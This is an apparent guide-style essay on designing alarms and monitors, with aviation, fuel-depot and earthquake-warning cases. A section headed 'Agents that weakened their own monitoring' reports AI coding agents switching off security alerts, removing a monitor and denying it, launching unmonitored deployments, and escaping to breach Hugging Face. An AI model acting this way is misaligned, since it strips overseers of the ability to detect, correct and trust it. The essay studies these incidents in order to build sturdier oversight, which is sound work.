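A better rule might not have saved the flight. Neither pilot mentioned the warning during the 54 seconds when it worked, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as spurious. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning stopped. The investigators thought the on-and-off warnings may have made it much harder for him to understand the situation, but they also thought it was probably too late by then to recover.

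During the investigation, the BEA, France's air accident agency, withdrew a draft recommendation about the stall warning as premature, according to Flying magazine. In its final recommendations in 2012, the BEA asked EASA, the European aviation safety agency, to require a review of how the warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low, but did not specify what the new rule should be.

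An alarm can hold its last valid vote until a valid reading clears it. The warning would then have continued through the stall, but a false warning would also continue if the readings became invalid before they returned to normal. Alternatively, the alarm can check whether a reading is plausible by using something the event doesn't disturb. An airspeed of 50 knots is believable on a runway but alarming at 35,000 feet, so a test that also checked whether the aircraft was flying could treat the two cases differently.

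The panel should also distinguish "invalid" from "normal". The A330's computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting, among many other messages. The investigators asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for disagreeing airspeeds.

Any filter that rejects extreme readings can cause the same problem, because extreme events produce such readings. For each filter, the designer can work out what readings the monitor would produce during the worst credible event and check that the filter would accept them.

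### When the vote cannot get out

A monitor may keep working and vote without the alarm reaching anyone. In the server room, a fire could cut power to the network switch that carries the detectors' signals. A runaway program could fill the network with traffic or take down the messaging service that sends alerts to staff.

The designer goes back through the list of what the monitors share and checks whether the event could affect each item. The designer also checks items that only one monitor uses, which the search for shared causes could ignore. A battery protects a detector from a power cut, but the sounder and everything connecting it to the detector also need power. A paging service outside the building would survive the fire but would still depend on the building's link to the outside.

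### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Fire or radiation can damage a monitor by accident, but an AI agent can read the code that connects it to its monitor, and its task may give it a reason to change that code.

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal coding work had weakened its *misalignment monitoring*, which looks for behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates the cases to 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team. In the second, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor, then told the programmer it hadn't. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted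 routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

In the first case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Anyone who looked could still find the evidence. In the second case, the new version of the program had no monitor to record anything.

Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Same-day detection could still mean a delay of many hours, whereas the monitor flagged the September escape described earlier within 15 minutes.

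OpenAI rated neither case P0, its highest severity level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the agents weren't attacking anything and that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected, which may explain the lower rating. But a severity scale based on visible harm will tend to underrate the loss of a monitor, because further harm is harder to see without it.

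OpenAI acknowledges that it has no "satisfying explanation" for why the agents did this. It is considering whether the models don't understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it. To tell these explanations apart, it plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see what they do next, and examine the models' internal activity. The answer matters for training the models, but an alarm designer has to deal with the lost monitor in either case.

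OpenAI immediately gave Auto-Review, the automated reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, so the new instructions fill a gap in an existing safeguard. It hasn't published how many attempts the updated reviewer catches. The company is also preparing a second change.

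The second change concerns the software that agents start. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI now plans to require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement.

The monitoring gap was simpler in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran without misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors on, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

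The replay is useful evidence that the monitors can recognise such an incident, although nobody outside the company has published a check of it. But a recording can't interfere with a monitor, whereas the real agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The replay measures the chance of a vote while the monitors work, but not the chance that live agents would have disabled them.

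### Heartbeats

The easiest way to detect a failed monitor is to have it send a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that shows it is working. If the monitor misses a set number of heartbeats, the panel raises a loss-of-signal alarm. The designer chooses that number and how often the monitor sends the signal.

Suppose a monitor sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. The table shows how quickly the panel would detect a dead monitor and how often lost heartbeats would cause a false loss-of-signal alarm.

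| Missed beats needed | Time to notice a dead monitor | False alarms from one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 seconds | About 9 a day |
| 2 in a row | 10 to 20 seconds | One every 4 months |
| 3 in a row | 20 to 30 seconds | One every 300 years |

Waiting for a second missed beat is worth the delay in most buildings. A company with 1,000 such monitors would still get about nine false alarms a day, so it would probably wait for a third. Real networks also tend to lose several messages in a row, so the last two rows are too optimistic. The designer should use the lengths of actual outages instead.

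If a heartbeat often goes missing, people learn to ignore its absence. Air traffic controllers expected radio contact from Air France 447 at about 02:20, six minutes after it crashed. Long-range radio over that part of the Atlantic was so unreliable that they treated the silence as normal. Controllers in neighbouring regions each waited for someone else to notice. About six hours passed between the last expected contact and the first emergency alert. The delay caused no deaths, since nobody could have survived the impact, but it held up the search.

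The control centre in Dakar even had a screen that showed the flight continuing. The centre had entered the flight plan by hand, and its computer moved a symbol along the planned route without receiving any signal from the aircraft. A panel that keeps displaying a monitor's last "all clear" is misleading in the same way. It should show how old each reading is and remove readings that are too old.

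A heartbeat also has to test the part that might fail. The overloaded radiation counter would keep sending heartbeats because its electronics still work. A monitor might also keep sending them if it was recording its findings but nobody was receiving its alerts. In that case, a better heartbeat is a test alert that travels the whole route from the monitor's output to the service that pages staff, where a separate system can check that it arrives. This takes more work to maintain, and the test alerts must not reach people so often that they start to ignore real ones.

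Software launched without a monitor never sends a first heartbeat, so an alarm that waits for heartbeats to stop won't fire. The panel needs a list of everything that should have a monitor, from a source such as the system that starts programs or allocates computers. It can then raise an alarm for anything on the list that hasn't reported. Someone has to keep the list complete. They also have to remove programs that have finished, or the panel will fill with alarms about them.

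### Count the loss of a monitor as a vote

When a monitor's signal is lost, an alarm can call a technician, or the trigger can treat the loss as a sign of the event. The earlier decision rule can help choose between them. Suppose the event disables a monitor 20% of the time, while the monitor's signal is lost on only 0.1% of ordinary days. The loss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.001 = 200. If the same monitor votes in 72% of all events and falsely on 1% of ordinary days, its vote has a ratio of 0.72/0.01 = 72, so losing the signal is stronger evidence of the event than receiving a vote.

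If the event happens on one day in 1,000, a dropout means about a 17% chance that the event is happening. Sounding the alarm on a dropout is worthwhile if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. This would raise the share of events caught from 72% to 92%, and false alarms only from 1% of days to 1.1%.

The result depends on how often the monitor drops out for ordinary reasons. If it did so on 5% of days, the ratio would fall to 4, and the alarm would be worthwhile only if a miss was at least 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Better power supplies and networks keep the monitor running and make its silence more informative. Announcing planned maintenance in advance also helps, because the panel can then ignore those dropouts.

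A detected attempt to interfere with a monitor is usually stronger evidence of an incident than silence, because crashes and power cuts can also silence a monitor. Three US agencies, including NIST, took a similar view in voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* summarises. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's controls, including those that ensure human oversight. Under that definition, an agent that disables its monitor without instruction can cause an incident even if it does nothing else wrong.

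False alarms would include engineers' legitimate changes to monitoring code and changes by agents that had permission to help. If each one evacuated a building or stopped all research, people would soon want an exemption, whereas a short pause is much less disruptive. OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alert was false. The user shouldn't rely only on the agent's own account to decide this, since the agent that removed its monitor on 6 October denied it when asked.

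### Keep one monitor out of reach

Heartbeats reveal that a monitor has failed but don't prevent the failure, so the designer can put at least one monitor where the event can't reach it. For example, a heat detector outside a server room can measure the temperature of the air leaving the room. In a nuclear plant, a detector farther from the radioactive material is less likely to overload.

A monitor farther from the event is less sensitive or slower. The outside heat detector responds only after the room is hot enough to warm the air in the duct. It is a useful backup under a single trigger, where the detectors inside can still catch a small fire, but under a concurrent trigger it would delay every alarm.

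For an AI agent, restricting permissions serves the same purpose as distance. The agent should not be able to edit its monitor, change who receives the alerts or delete the records. Independent sources also help. The US agencies recommend routing any network access agents need through a monitored gateway, and OpenAI's most thorough layer of review compares an agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

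A gateway monitors the agent's traffic but not its reasoning, so it may miss a problem until the agent contacts something outside. All the traffic must also pass through the gateway, so work stops if it fails closed, and traffic continues unmonitored if it fails open. Restricting permissions also means that engineers can no longer ask an agent to repair a faulty monitor without someone else approving the change.

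### How disabled monitors change the voting rule

In the earlier comparison of rules with equal false-alarm rates, requiring two monitors to agree caught more events than letting either one sound the alarm. That comparison assumed both monitors were working. The table shows the results when the event has an independent chance d of disabling each monitor. The last column adds the two monitors' scores, counting a disabled monitor's score as zero.

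| Chance that the event disables each monitor | Events caught under 1oo2 | Events caught under 2oo2 | Events caught by adding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 58% | 69% |
| 10% | 44% | 47% | 58% |
| 15% | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 37% | 47% |
| 30% | 36% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% | 15% | 22% |

The two voting rules are level when d is about 15%. The figure comes from the two detection rates. A working monitor catches 28.3% of events at the high set point that 1oo2 needs and 76.4% at the lower one that 2oo2 allows. If u is the chance that a monitor survives, so that u = 1 − d, the rules catch equally many events when

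1 − (1 − 0.283u)² = (0.764u)²

The solution is u ≈ 0.85. When d exceeds about 36%, the 2oo2 pair is worse than a single monitor with the same chance of being disabled and the same false-alarm rate. Adding the monitors' scores works better than both voting rules until d reaches roughly that level, because one very high score can make up for the other monitor being disabled.

The crossover moves if the monitors don't share the risk in this way. If the event can reach only one monitor, 2oo2 remains the better rule until the chance of losing that monitor is about 26%. If the event always disables both or neither, 2oo2 remains better at every value of d, but both rules lose the same fraction of their detections and neither has a spare monitor. Changing the vote can't fix that, so the designer has to move or protect a monitor.

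The comparison changes again if the panel counts a dropout as a vote for the alarm. With d at 15%, and assuming the panel notices every dropout in time, 2oo2 would catch 64% of events instead of 42%, and 1oo2 would catch 63%. If each monitor also drops out on 1% of ordinary days, false alarms would rise from 1% of days to 1.2% under 2oo2, but to 3% under 1oo2, where a single dropout is enough to sound the alarm. A designer who can reliably detect dropouts therefore has less reason to stop requiring both monitors to agree.

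The 15% figure applies only to this example, so a designer should repeat the calculation with the real monitors' detection rates. Estimating d is harder. A monitor must get through 19 realistic drills without being disabled before the designer can be 95% confident that its d is below 15%, and a drill counts only if it exposes the monitor to the heat, radiation, traffic or agent behaviour that might disable it. If such drills would be too dangerous or expensive, the designer can test the parts separately and compare the rules across the plausible range of d.

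## Decide what the alarm does when a monitor is faulty, removed or outvoted

An alarm built around three monitors will sometimes have to run on two, because one has broken or a technician has taken it out for testing. The designer should decide in advance how the alarm will behave then. Otherwise whoever is on duty will decide, probably under pressure to keep the process running.

### When one of three monitors is out

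Suppose the alarm normally uses 2oo3. When one monitor is out, the alarm can require votes from both remaining monitors (2oo2) or a vote from either one (1oo2), or the operators can stop the process until the third monitor is back. The table uses the independent monitors from the earlier examples, each catching 90% of events and voting falsely on 1% of ordinary days. It covers 100,000 days with 100 events.

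| State of the alarm | Events missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three monitors, 2oo3 | 3 | 30 |
| One out, continue as 2oo2 | 19 | 10 |
| One out, continue as 1oo2 | 1 | 1,990 |
| One out, stop the process | None, if the event can't happen while it is stopped | None |

If one monitor is out for a week for repair, 1oo2 has about a 13% chance of raising a false alarm in that time. Under 2oo2, the chance that an event happens and the alarm misses it is about 0.13%. The expected harm is the same under both rules when a miss is about 110 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1oo2 is better if a miss is worse than that.

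If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, switching to 1oo2 after losing one of three monitors does hardly more total harm than having all three. Continuing as 2oo2 does almost seven times as much. A designer who does nothing gets 2oo2, because a panel that still waits for two votes now needs both remaining monitors.

To get 1oo2 instead, the technician who removes a monitor has to set the panel to count the empty input as a vote for the alarm. Either remaining monitor can then trigger the alarm alone.

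Stopping costs more in most plants. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a day on 1oo2 does about 3% as much expected harm as one false alarm, so stopping makes sense only if a day's shutdown costs less than that. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, a day on 1oo2 does about as much expected harm as one false alarm, and many operators would stop. An AI developer can often pause its agents for much less than it costs to shut down a refinery.

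The plan also has to cover the loss of another monitor. With only one working, a panel that still requires two votes can't sound the alarm. If the panel accepts a single vote, the alarm misses the 10% of events that the last monitor misses, and no spare remains.

### Limit the time in bypass

Engineers call a monitor *bypassed* when someone has set the panel to ignore it. A bypass lets people test or repair the monitor without setting off the alarm, but it also lets them leave a faulty monitor out indefinitely. A bypass limit sets how long a bypass may last.

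A designer can estimate a limit on bypass time from the voting figures. If the alarm drops from 2oo3 to 2oo2 during a bypass, each 1% of the year in bypass adds about 0.16 percentage points to the 2.8% of events it misses. A designer who will accept a tenth more misses can therefore allow about six days of bypass a year. If the alarm switches to 1oo2 instead, five or six days of bypass a year will double the number of false alarms.

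Bypasses matter more when the monitors are very reliable. In the earlier example of devices that each fail on 1% of demands, a 1oo2 pair with no shared causes of failure misses 0.013% of demands. While one device is in bypass, the other misses 1%, about 75 times as many. One week of bypass raises the year's average to 0.032%, so that week accounts for more missed demands than the other 51 combined. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the same week makes the average only about 15% higher, because the pair already misses far more demands without a bypass.

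When the time limit on bypassing a monitor expires, the panel could count the missing monitor as a vote to alarm, or the rules could require operators to stop the process unless someone outside the shift approves an extension. The limit should apply to the total days bypassed in a year, since ten short bypasses do as much harm as one long bypass of the same total length. The rules should also forbid bypassing a monitor while its partner is unreliable.

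### Faults that nobody has noticed

Bypass limits apply only to monitors known to be out of service. A monitor with a latent fault stays in the vote, with no time limit running, until someone finds the fault. If such faults occur at rate λ and the monitor is tested every T, the earlier formula gives the fraction of time it is out of action as about λT/2.

A monitor that develops a latent fault once in ten years is out of action 5% of the time if it is tested annually, or about 18 days a year on average. Monthly tests cut that to a day and a half. For faults that reveal themselves at once, The 61508 Association replaces T/2, half the test interval, with the repair time. If a heartbeat exposed every fault immediately and each repair took three days, the monitor would be out of action for about seven hours a year.

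These figures assume that the test finds every fault. The 61508 Association's formulas include a separate term for faults that the test can't find, which last until someone replaces the monitor. Suppose the annual test finds nine faults in ten, and the plant replaces the monitor after ten years. The faults that the test can find keep the monitor dead for 4.5% of the time, and the rest keep it dead for another 5%. Monthly testing would only reduce the total from 9.5% to about 5.4%, so a more thorough test would help more than testing more often.

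Tests also take the monitor out of service. If each one lasts a time t, the monitor is unavailable for about

λT/2 + t/T

of the time, which is lowest when T = √(2t/λ). For the same monitor and a four-hour test, the best interval is about five weeks, and the monitor is then out for about 1% of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to 2.5%, nearly all of it caused by the testing.

A technician can also leave the monitor disabled after a test. If this happens once in 50 tests and the next test corrects it, the monitor is disabled for a further 2% of the time. Changing the interval between tests does not change that 2%, because more frequent testing causes more of these mistakes but corrects each one sooner.

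### Buncefield

Almost all of these problems occurred together at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, according to the official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912. A single gauge supplied both the level displayed in the control room and three alarms set at increasingly high levels. An independent switch, set higher still, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the pipeline valves.

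The gauge stuck at 03:05. The display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms could sound. The switch didn't work either. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. People noticed the vapour, and someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. That started a firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that caused the explosion. Nobody died, but more than 40 people were injured and the fire burned for five days.

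The four alarms depended on two monitors, and both had a record of trouble. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor. No one established why it stuck. The 14 faults were missing from the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

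The switch had failed because of its test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and a padlock was meant to hold it level afterwards. If the lever dropped below level, it disabled the switch. The manufacturer had included that lower position for detecting low levels in other tanks, so it had no use on Tank 912. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was for preventing tampering and didn't fit it. Periodic tests therefore left the lever either in the disabling position or free to fall into it. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, even if nobody fits the padlock.

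Buncefield had also knowingly run tanks for long periods without a working switch. By the first week of April 2004 staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but the tank stayed in use, and a new switch didn't arrive until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a switch for at least nine months. Management never considered the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch together, although, as the COMAH Competent Authority points out, each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device.

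Comparing the gauge's reading with the flow in the pipeline could have shown that the gauge was stuck. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the lower of the two flow rates that investigators reported for that night, the tank gained about 1.5% of its capacity every ten minutes, so a level that stayed flat for that long during a delivery would be suspicious. The site sometimes filled tankers from a tank that was still receiving fuel, so the check would have needed the flow out of the tank as well as the flow in. Supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in this pipeline.

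Accounts differ on whether the gauge system could have made such a check. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data were inconsistent. According to a paper on the website of the EU's Joint Research Centre, the installed system already had a discrepancy alarm, but staff apparently hadn't set it up correctly for Tank 912.

### Engine fire detectors that change their own rule

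Some alarms change the rule automatically when they lose a monitor. Aircraft engines often have two heat-sensing loops. While both work, the system warns of a fire only when both detect one, because a false warning could lead the crew to shut down a healthy engine. Once one loop has failed, the rule changes from 2oo2 to 1oo1, so the other loop can trigger the warning alone.

With the monitors from the earlier table, the change would reduce misses from 19% to 10% but increase false alarms a hundredfold. If the rule stayed at 2oo2 after a loop failed, the system would miss every fire.

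This works only if the system detects that the loop has failed. Suppose each loop is in a failed state 1% of the time, independently of the other.

| Share of loop faults the system notices | Time without a working fire warning |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| All | 0.01% |

If every fault is noticed, the pair is as well protected against dead loops as a 1oo2 alarm, and it still filters false votes while both loops work. Even a few unnoticed faults remove most of that benefit, because one hidden dead loop stops the pair from raising an alarm. The designer also has to decide what happens if both loops fail within seconds of each other. A fire could have burned through them, so treating the double failure as a fire warning is safer than reporting two faults.

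### When the majority is wrong

Changing the rule is harder when the monitors disagree and none has reported a fault. A 2oo3 system usually follows the two monitors that agree, which gives the wrong result if both have failed in the same way.

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on XL Airways flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. The crew were checking the aircraft before returning it to its owner. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) explains that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise, locking both at nearly the same angle.

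Albright, a pilot who quotes the investigation's findings at length, reports that two of the three sensors had stuck at about the same time and at almost identical values, so the aircraft's own checks gave no warning even though the third sensor still worked.

The crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to see its automatic stall protection take over, although Airbus's manual called for that check at 14,000 feet. The protection never activated. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the third sensor then set off the stall warning. The captain increased thrust, but the aircraft had already trimmed itself fully nose-up, and he lost control. A better vote might have prevented the crash, but the crew's improvised plan and lack of test training also contributed to it.

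The automatic protection and the warning used the same three sensors. The protection relied on the two frozen sensors and did nothing, while the one working sensor was enough to trigger the warning.

BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, describes the voting rule on an Airbus A321. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in November 2014 as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard. Each sensor supplies its own air data unit. The flight computers reject a unit if its angle differs too much from the average of all three, and they use only units 1 and 2 as long as both are accepted.

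When two of the three sensors are stuck at the same wrong value, this rule always favors rejecting the correct one, because the average lies two-thirds of the way from the correct reading to the stuck one. For example, if two sensors are stuck at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°, the average is 3.5°. The correct reading is 2° from the average and the wrong ones are 1° from it, so the correct sensor reaches the rejection limit first.

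On the A321, the frozen angle of about 4.5° was harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and had dropped to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The protection pushed the nose down, and the descent reached about 4,000 feet a minute before the commander stopped it. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only correct one.

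The crew later switched off that sensor's unit themselves, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground realised from the readings that the other two sensors might be frozen. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers then had too few accepted sources, so the protection switched off and the aircraft flew normally.

The same kind of fault stopped the protection from acting in 2008 and made it act wrongly in 2014. A monitor with a stuck reading may fail to vote or may vote falsely, depending on where the set point is, so a designer should test both cases. In December 2014 EASA required a crew procedure for switching off two of the three units. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) then required airlines to replace sensors.

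How far to trust a majority depends on how often sensors fail together. Suppose each sensor fails alone on one flight in 10,000, and sensors 1 and 2 freeze together on one in 100,000. When sensor 3 disagrees with the other two, the majority is wrong about one time in 11. If failures were independent, the majority would be wrong in at most about one in 10,000 of these disagreements.

When monitors disagree, a different kind of evidence can show which are right. On flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack and another from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The estimates diverged, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. A simpler check is to flag any angle reading that stays exactly constant while speed and height change. On the A321, the readings stayed frozen for about an hour and a half.

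### When one sensor could push the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite weakness. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* recounts that in the second, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor failed just after take-off and supplied wrong data before MCAS activated.

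Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes an older 737 that already compared its two angle-of-attack sensors and displayed a message when they differed by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. That message left the decision to the pilots, whereas MCAS moved the controls.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree. Two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but disabling MCAS doesn't require knowing that. If each sensor failed on one flight in 100,000, the old design could act wrongly that often. The new one would lose MCAS about twice that often, but would act wrongly only if both sensors gave similar false readings, for example because both were frozen at the same angle.

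### What a disagreement should do

Disagreement between monitors should block the action when a false action is dangerous, and raise the alarm when missing an event is dangerous. The earlier decision rule leads to the same conclusion. With two of the example monitors, one vote and one silence multiply the odds of an event by about 9, while two votes multiply them by 8,100. If the event happens on one day in 1,000 and a false action is as harmful as a miss, the evidence has to multiply the odds by at least 999, so only agreement is enough. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1 and a split vote is enough.

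One system often needs both answers, because an automatic action and a warning to a person carry different risks:

| Function | Harm from acting falsely | Harm from staying silent | When the monitors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS pushes the nose down | It can crash the aircraft | Pilots fly without it | Disable it and tell them |
| Stall warning | It distracts the crew | The aircraft may stall unnoticed | Sound it |
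| High-level alarm on a fuel tank | A delivery stops | The tank may overflow | Sound it and stop filling |

Airbus already separates the automatic action from the warning on the A320. Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings*, about a British Airways flight approaching Heathrow in July 2026, explains that when the computers can't determine which air data is reliable, the automatic protection stops working but an audible stall warning remains. UK investigators have not finished their inquiry into that flight.

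An inhibited action should always produce a fault message, because the people who relied on it now have to do it themselves. The disagreement should also start the bypass clock, since at least one monitor is probably wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Some actions are dangerous both when they are triggered falsely and when they fail to happen, so neither answer is good enough for them. If the process has a safe stopped state, the system can switch to it. An aircraft in flight has none, so its designer needs another source of evidence that is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first two.

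## Match the response to the strength of the trigger

One alarm can start several responses, and each response can have its own trigger. In the server room, a guard could go and look if either detector signals a fire, while the panel would release the fire-suppression gas only if both do. The designer then doesn't need a single rule that suits both a minor response and a drastic one.

### Give each response its own threshold

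The earlier decision rule weighs the evidence against the harm from a false alarm, and most of that harm depends on the response. In an example with two of the earlier independent monitors, each catches 90% of events and votes falsely on 1% of ordinary days, and the event happens on one day in 1,000.

| What the monitors have reported | Chance that the event is happening | A response is worth starting if a miss is more than |
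|---|---|---|
| One vote, and the other monitor hasn't answered | 8% | 11 times as bad as a false start |
| One vote, and the other monitor has stayed silent | 0.9% | 110 times as bad |
| Two votes | 89% | An eighth as bad |

Pausing one program for ten minutes disrupts so little that a single vote can justify it. If the other monitor then checks and finds nothing, the chance of an event falls to 0.9% and the operators can undo the pause. Shutting down a whole data centre may be worthwhile only after two votes.

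Over 100,000 days with 100 events, the three possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Events that get a shutdown | Events that get only a pause | Events that get nothing | False shutdowns | False pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on one vote | 99 | 0 | 1 | 1,990 | 0 |
| Shut down on two votes | 81 | 0 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Pause on one vote, shut down on two | 81 | 18 | 1 | 10 | 1,990 |

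If a shutdown costs 100 times as much as a pause, the graded design's false alarms cost about as much as 30 shutdowns. Shutting down on every vote would cost as much as 1,990. The graded design's weakness is that 18 events get only a pause, during which somebody has to find out what is happening. If that person recognises two thirds of these events, 12 more get a shutdown and seven in 100 still don't.

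The calculation also depends on the pause causing as little disruption, and being as easy to reverse, as the designer thinks. A pause that destroys hours of unsaved work is disruptive and irreversible, and staff will soon look for ways to avoid it.

### Fit the wait to the time left

Waiting for a second vote is useful only if the response can still work afterwards. Let H be the time from the first vote to the harm, and R the time the response needs to take effect. The longest affordable wait is then

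H − R

Suppose a fire in the server room becomes deadly four minutes after the first detector triggers. Evacuation takes three and a half minutes, so it can wait only 30 seconds for the second detector. The gas takes one minute to work, so it can wait three minutes. The panel could therefore sound the evacuation alarm when one detector triggers and release the gas only when both have, which also gives people time to leave before the gas discharges.

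H is uncertain, so the designer should base it on the fastest event the alarm is meant to catch rather than on an average. If half of all fires spread faster than the average, a wait that uses the whole average margin is too long for that half.

A reversible first step can sometimes give investigators time to confirm an alarm. If pausing an AI agent stops the harm from growing, they can take an hour to look for a second sign without losing the chance to prevent it. Nobody can pause an earthquake, so the design of an earthquake alarm has to account for every second lost to confirmation.

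### One station for a forecast, two for a public warning

An earthquake sends out weak P waves, which travel at about 7 kilometres a second, and S waves, which travel at about 4 and cause most of the shaking. A warning system detects the P waves near the source to alert people farther away before the S waves arrive. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の概要や処理手法に関する技術的参考資料* (2024), a technical reference on Japan's system, sets out different triggers for two kinds of message.

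A single station can trigger a *forecast*. If the vertical shaking there reaches 100 gal, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, the agency immediately reports strong shaking nearby, without first working out where the earthquake began. It calls these reports its fastest and least reliable information. It also issues a forecast when it estimates a magnitude of at least 3.5 or a shaking intensity of at least 3 on Japan's scale, which runs from 0 to 7.

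A *public warning* requires data from at least two stations and a predicted intensity of at least "lower 5", the weaker half of level 5. The Japan Meteorological Agency has required two stations since it planned the public service, as its *一般向け緊急地震速報の配信について* (2007) shows. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, computers send both kinds of message to broadcasters, phone companies and businesses automatically once the conditions are met, so no person checks them first.

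The Japan Meteorological Agency also includes less information in a forecast when the evidence is weak. If it has estimated the source from only one station, it leaves out the predicted intensity, because an accident, a lightning strike or a faulty instrument could have produced the signal. Its guidance for receiving equipment recommends that machines that respond automatically notify users when they have acted on low-accuracy information.

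Where the agency has installed two sensors side by side at a single station, its noise filter accepts a detection only if both respond. This rejects false detections caused by a fault in one sensor, but not those caused by a nearby accident that shakes both, so a second station some distance away is still useful.

If no second station detects the earthquake within a set time, the agency automatically cancels the forecast. On islands, however, it keeps the forecast if strong enough shaking continues. A remote island may have no neighbouring station close enough to confirm the earthquake in time, so the lack of a second detection is weak evidence that nothing happened.

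### What the second station costs

Waiting for a second station delays the alert more when the stations are farther apart. Suppose an earthquake starts 10 kilometres directly below one station, and the next station is 25 kilometres away along the surface. The P waves reach them after 1.4 and 3.8 seconds, and the system then needs two seconds to process the data and deliver a message.

| | One station | Two stations |
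|---|---|---|
| Message arrives after | 3.4 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Distance from the epicentre within which it arrives too late | 9 km | 21 km |
| Warning for a town 50 km away | 9.3 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

Waiting for the second station delays the alarm by 2.4 seconds. This shortens the warning for the town 50 kilometres away by a quarter and makes the area that gets no warning five times as large. The people in that area are close to the epicentre, where the shaking is usually strongest. A denser network would help them more than any change in the voting rule, because a second station would detect the earthquake sooner.

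When a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Hokkaido on 6 September 2018, for example, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first public warning 7.3 seconds after detection, according to its *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会 技術部会（第９回）* (2019), a paper for the committee that evaluates the system. The earthquake began 37 kilometres down, so at the typical wave speeds above, strong shaking would have reached everyone within at least 34 kilometres of the epicentre by the time of the warning. The system waited for a second station for only part of those 7.3 seconds, because it also had to estimate the earthquake's size.

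### Errors that a second station does not prevent

The same committee paper lists two earthquakes that reached lower 5 or above without a public warning. Both misses came from predicted intensities that were too low:

| Earthquake | Highest predicted intensity | Measured intensity | Needed for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Nagano, 25 May 2018 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Kumamoto, 26 January 2019 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

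The Nagano prediction fell a tenth of a unit short of the set point. A slightly lower set point would have triggered a warning, but the agency took 33 seconds to issue its first forecast, so many people would have felt the shaking before being warned. A warning for the Kumamoto earthquake would have required a much lower set point, which would also have triggered many more warnings for shaking too weak to matter.

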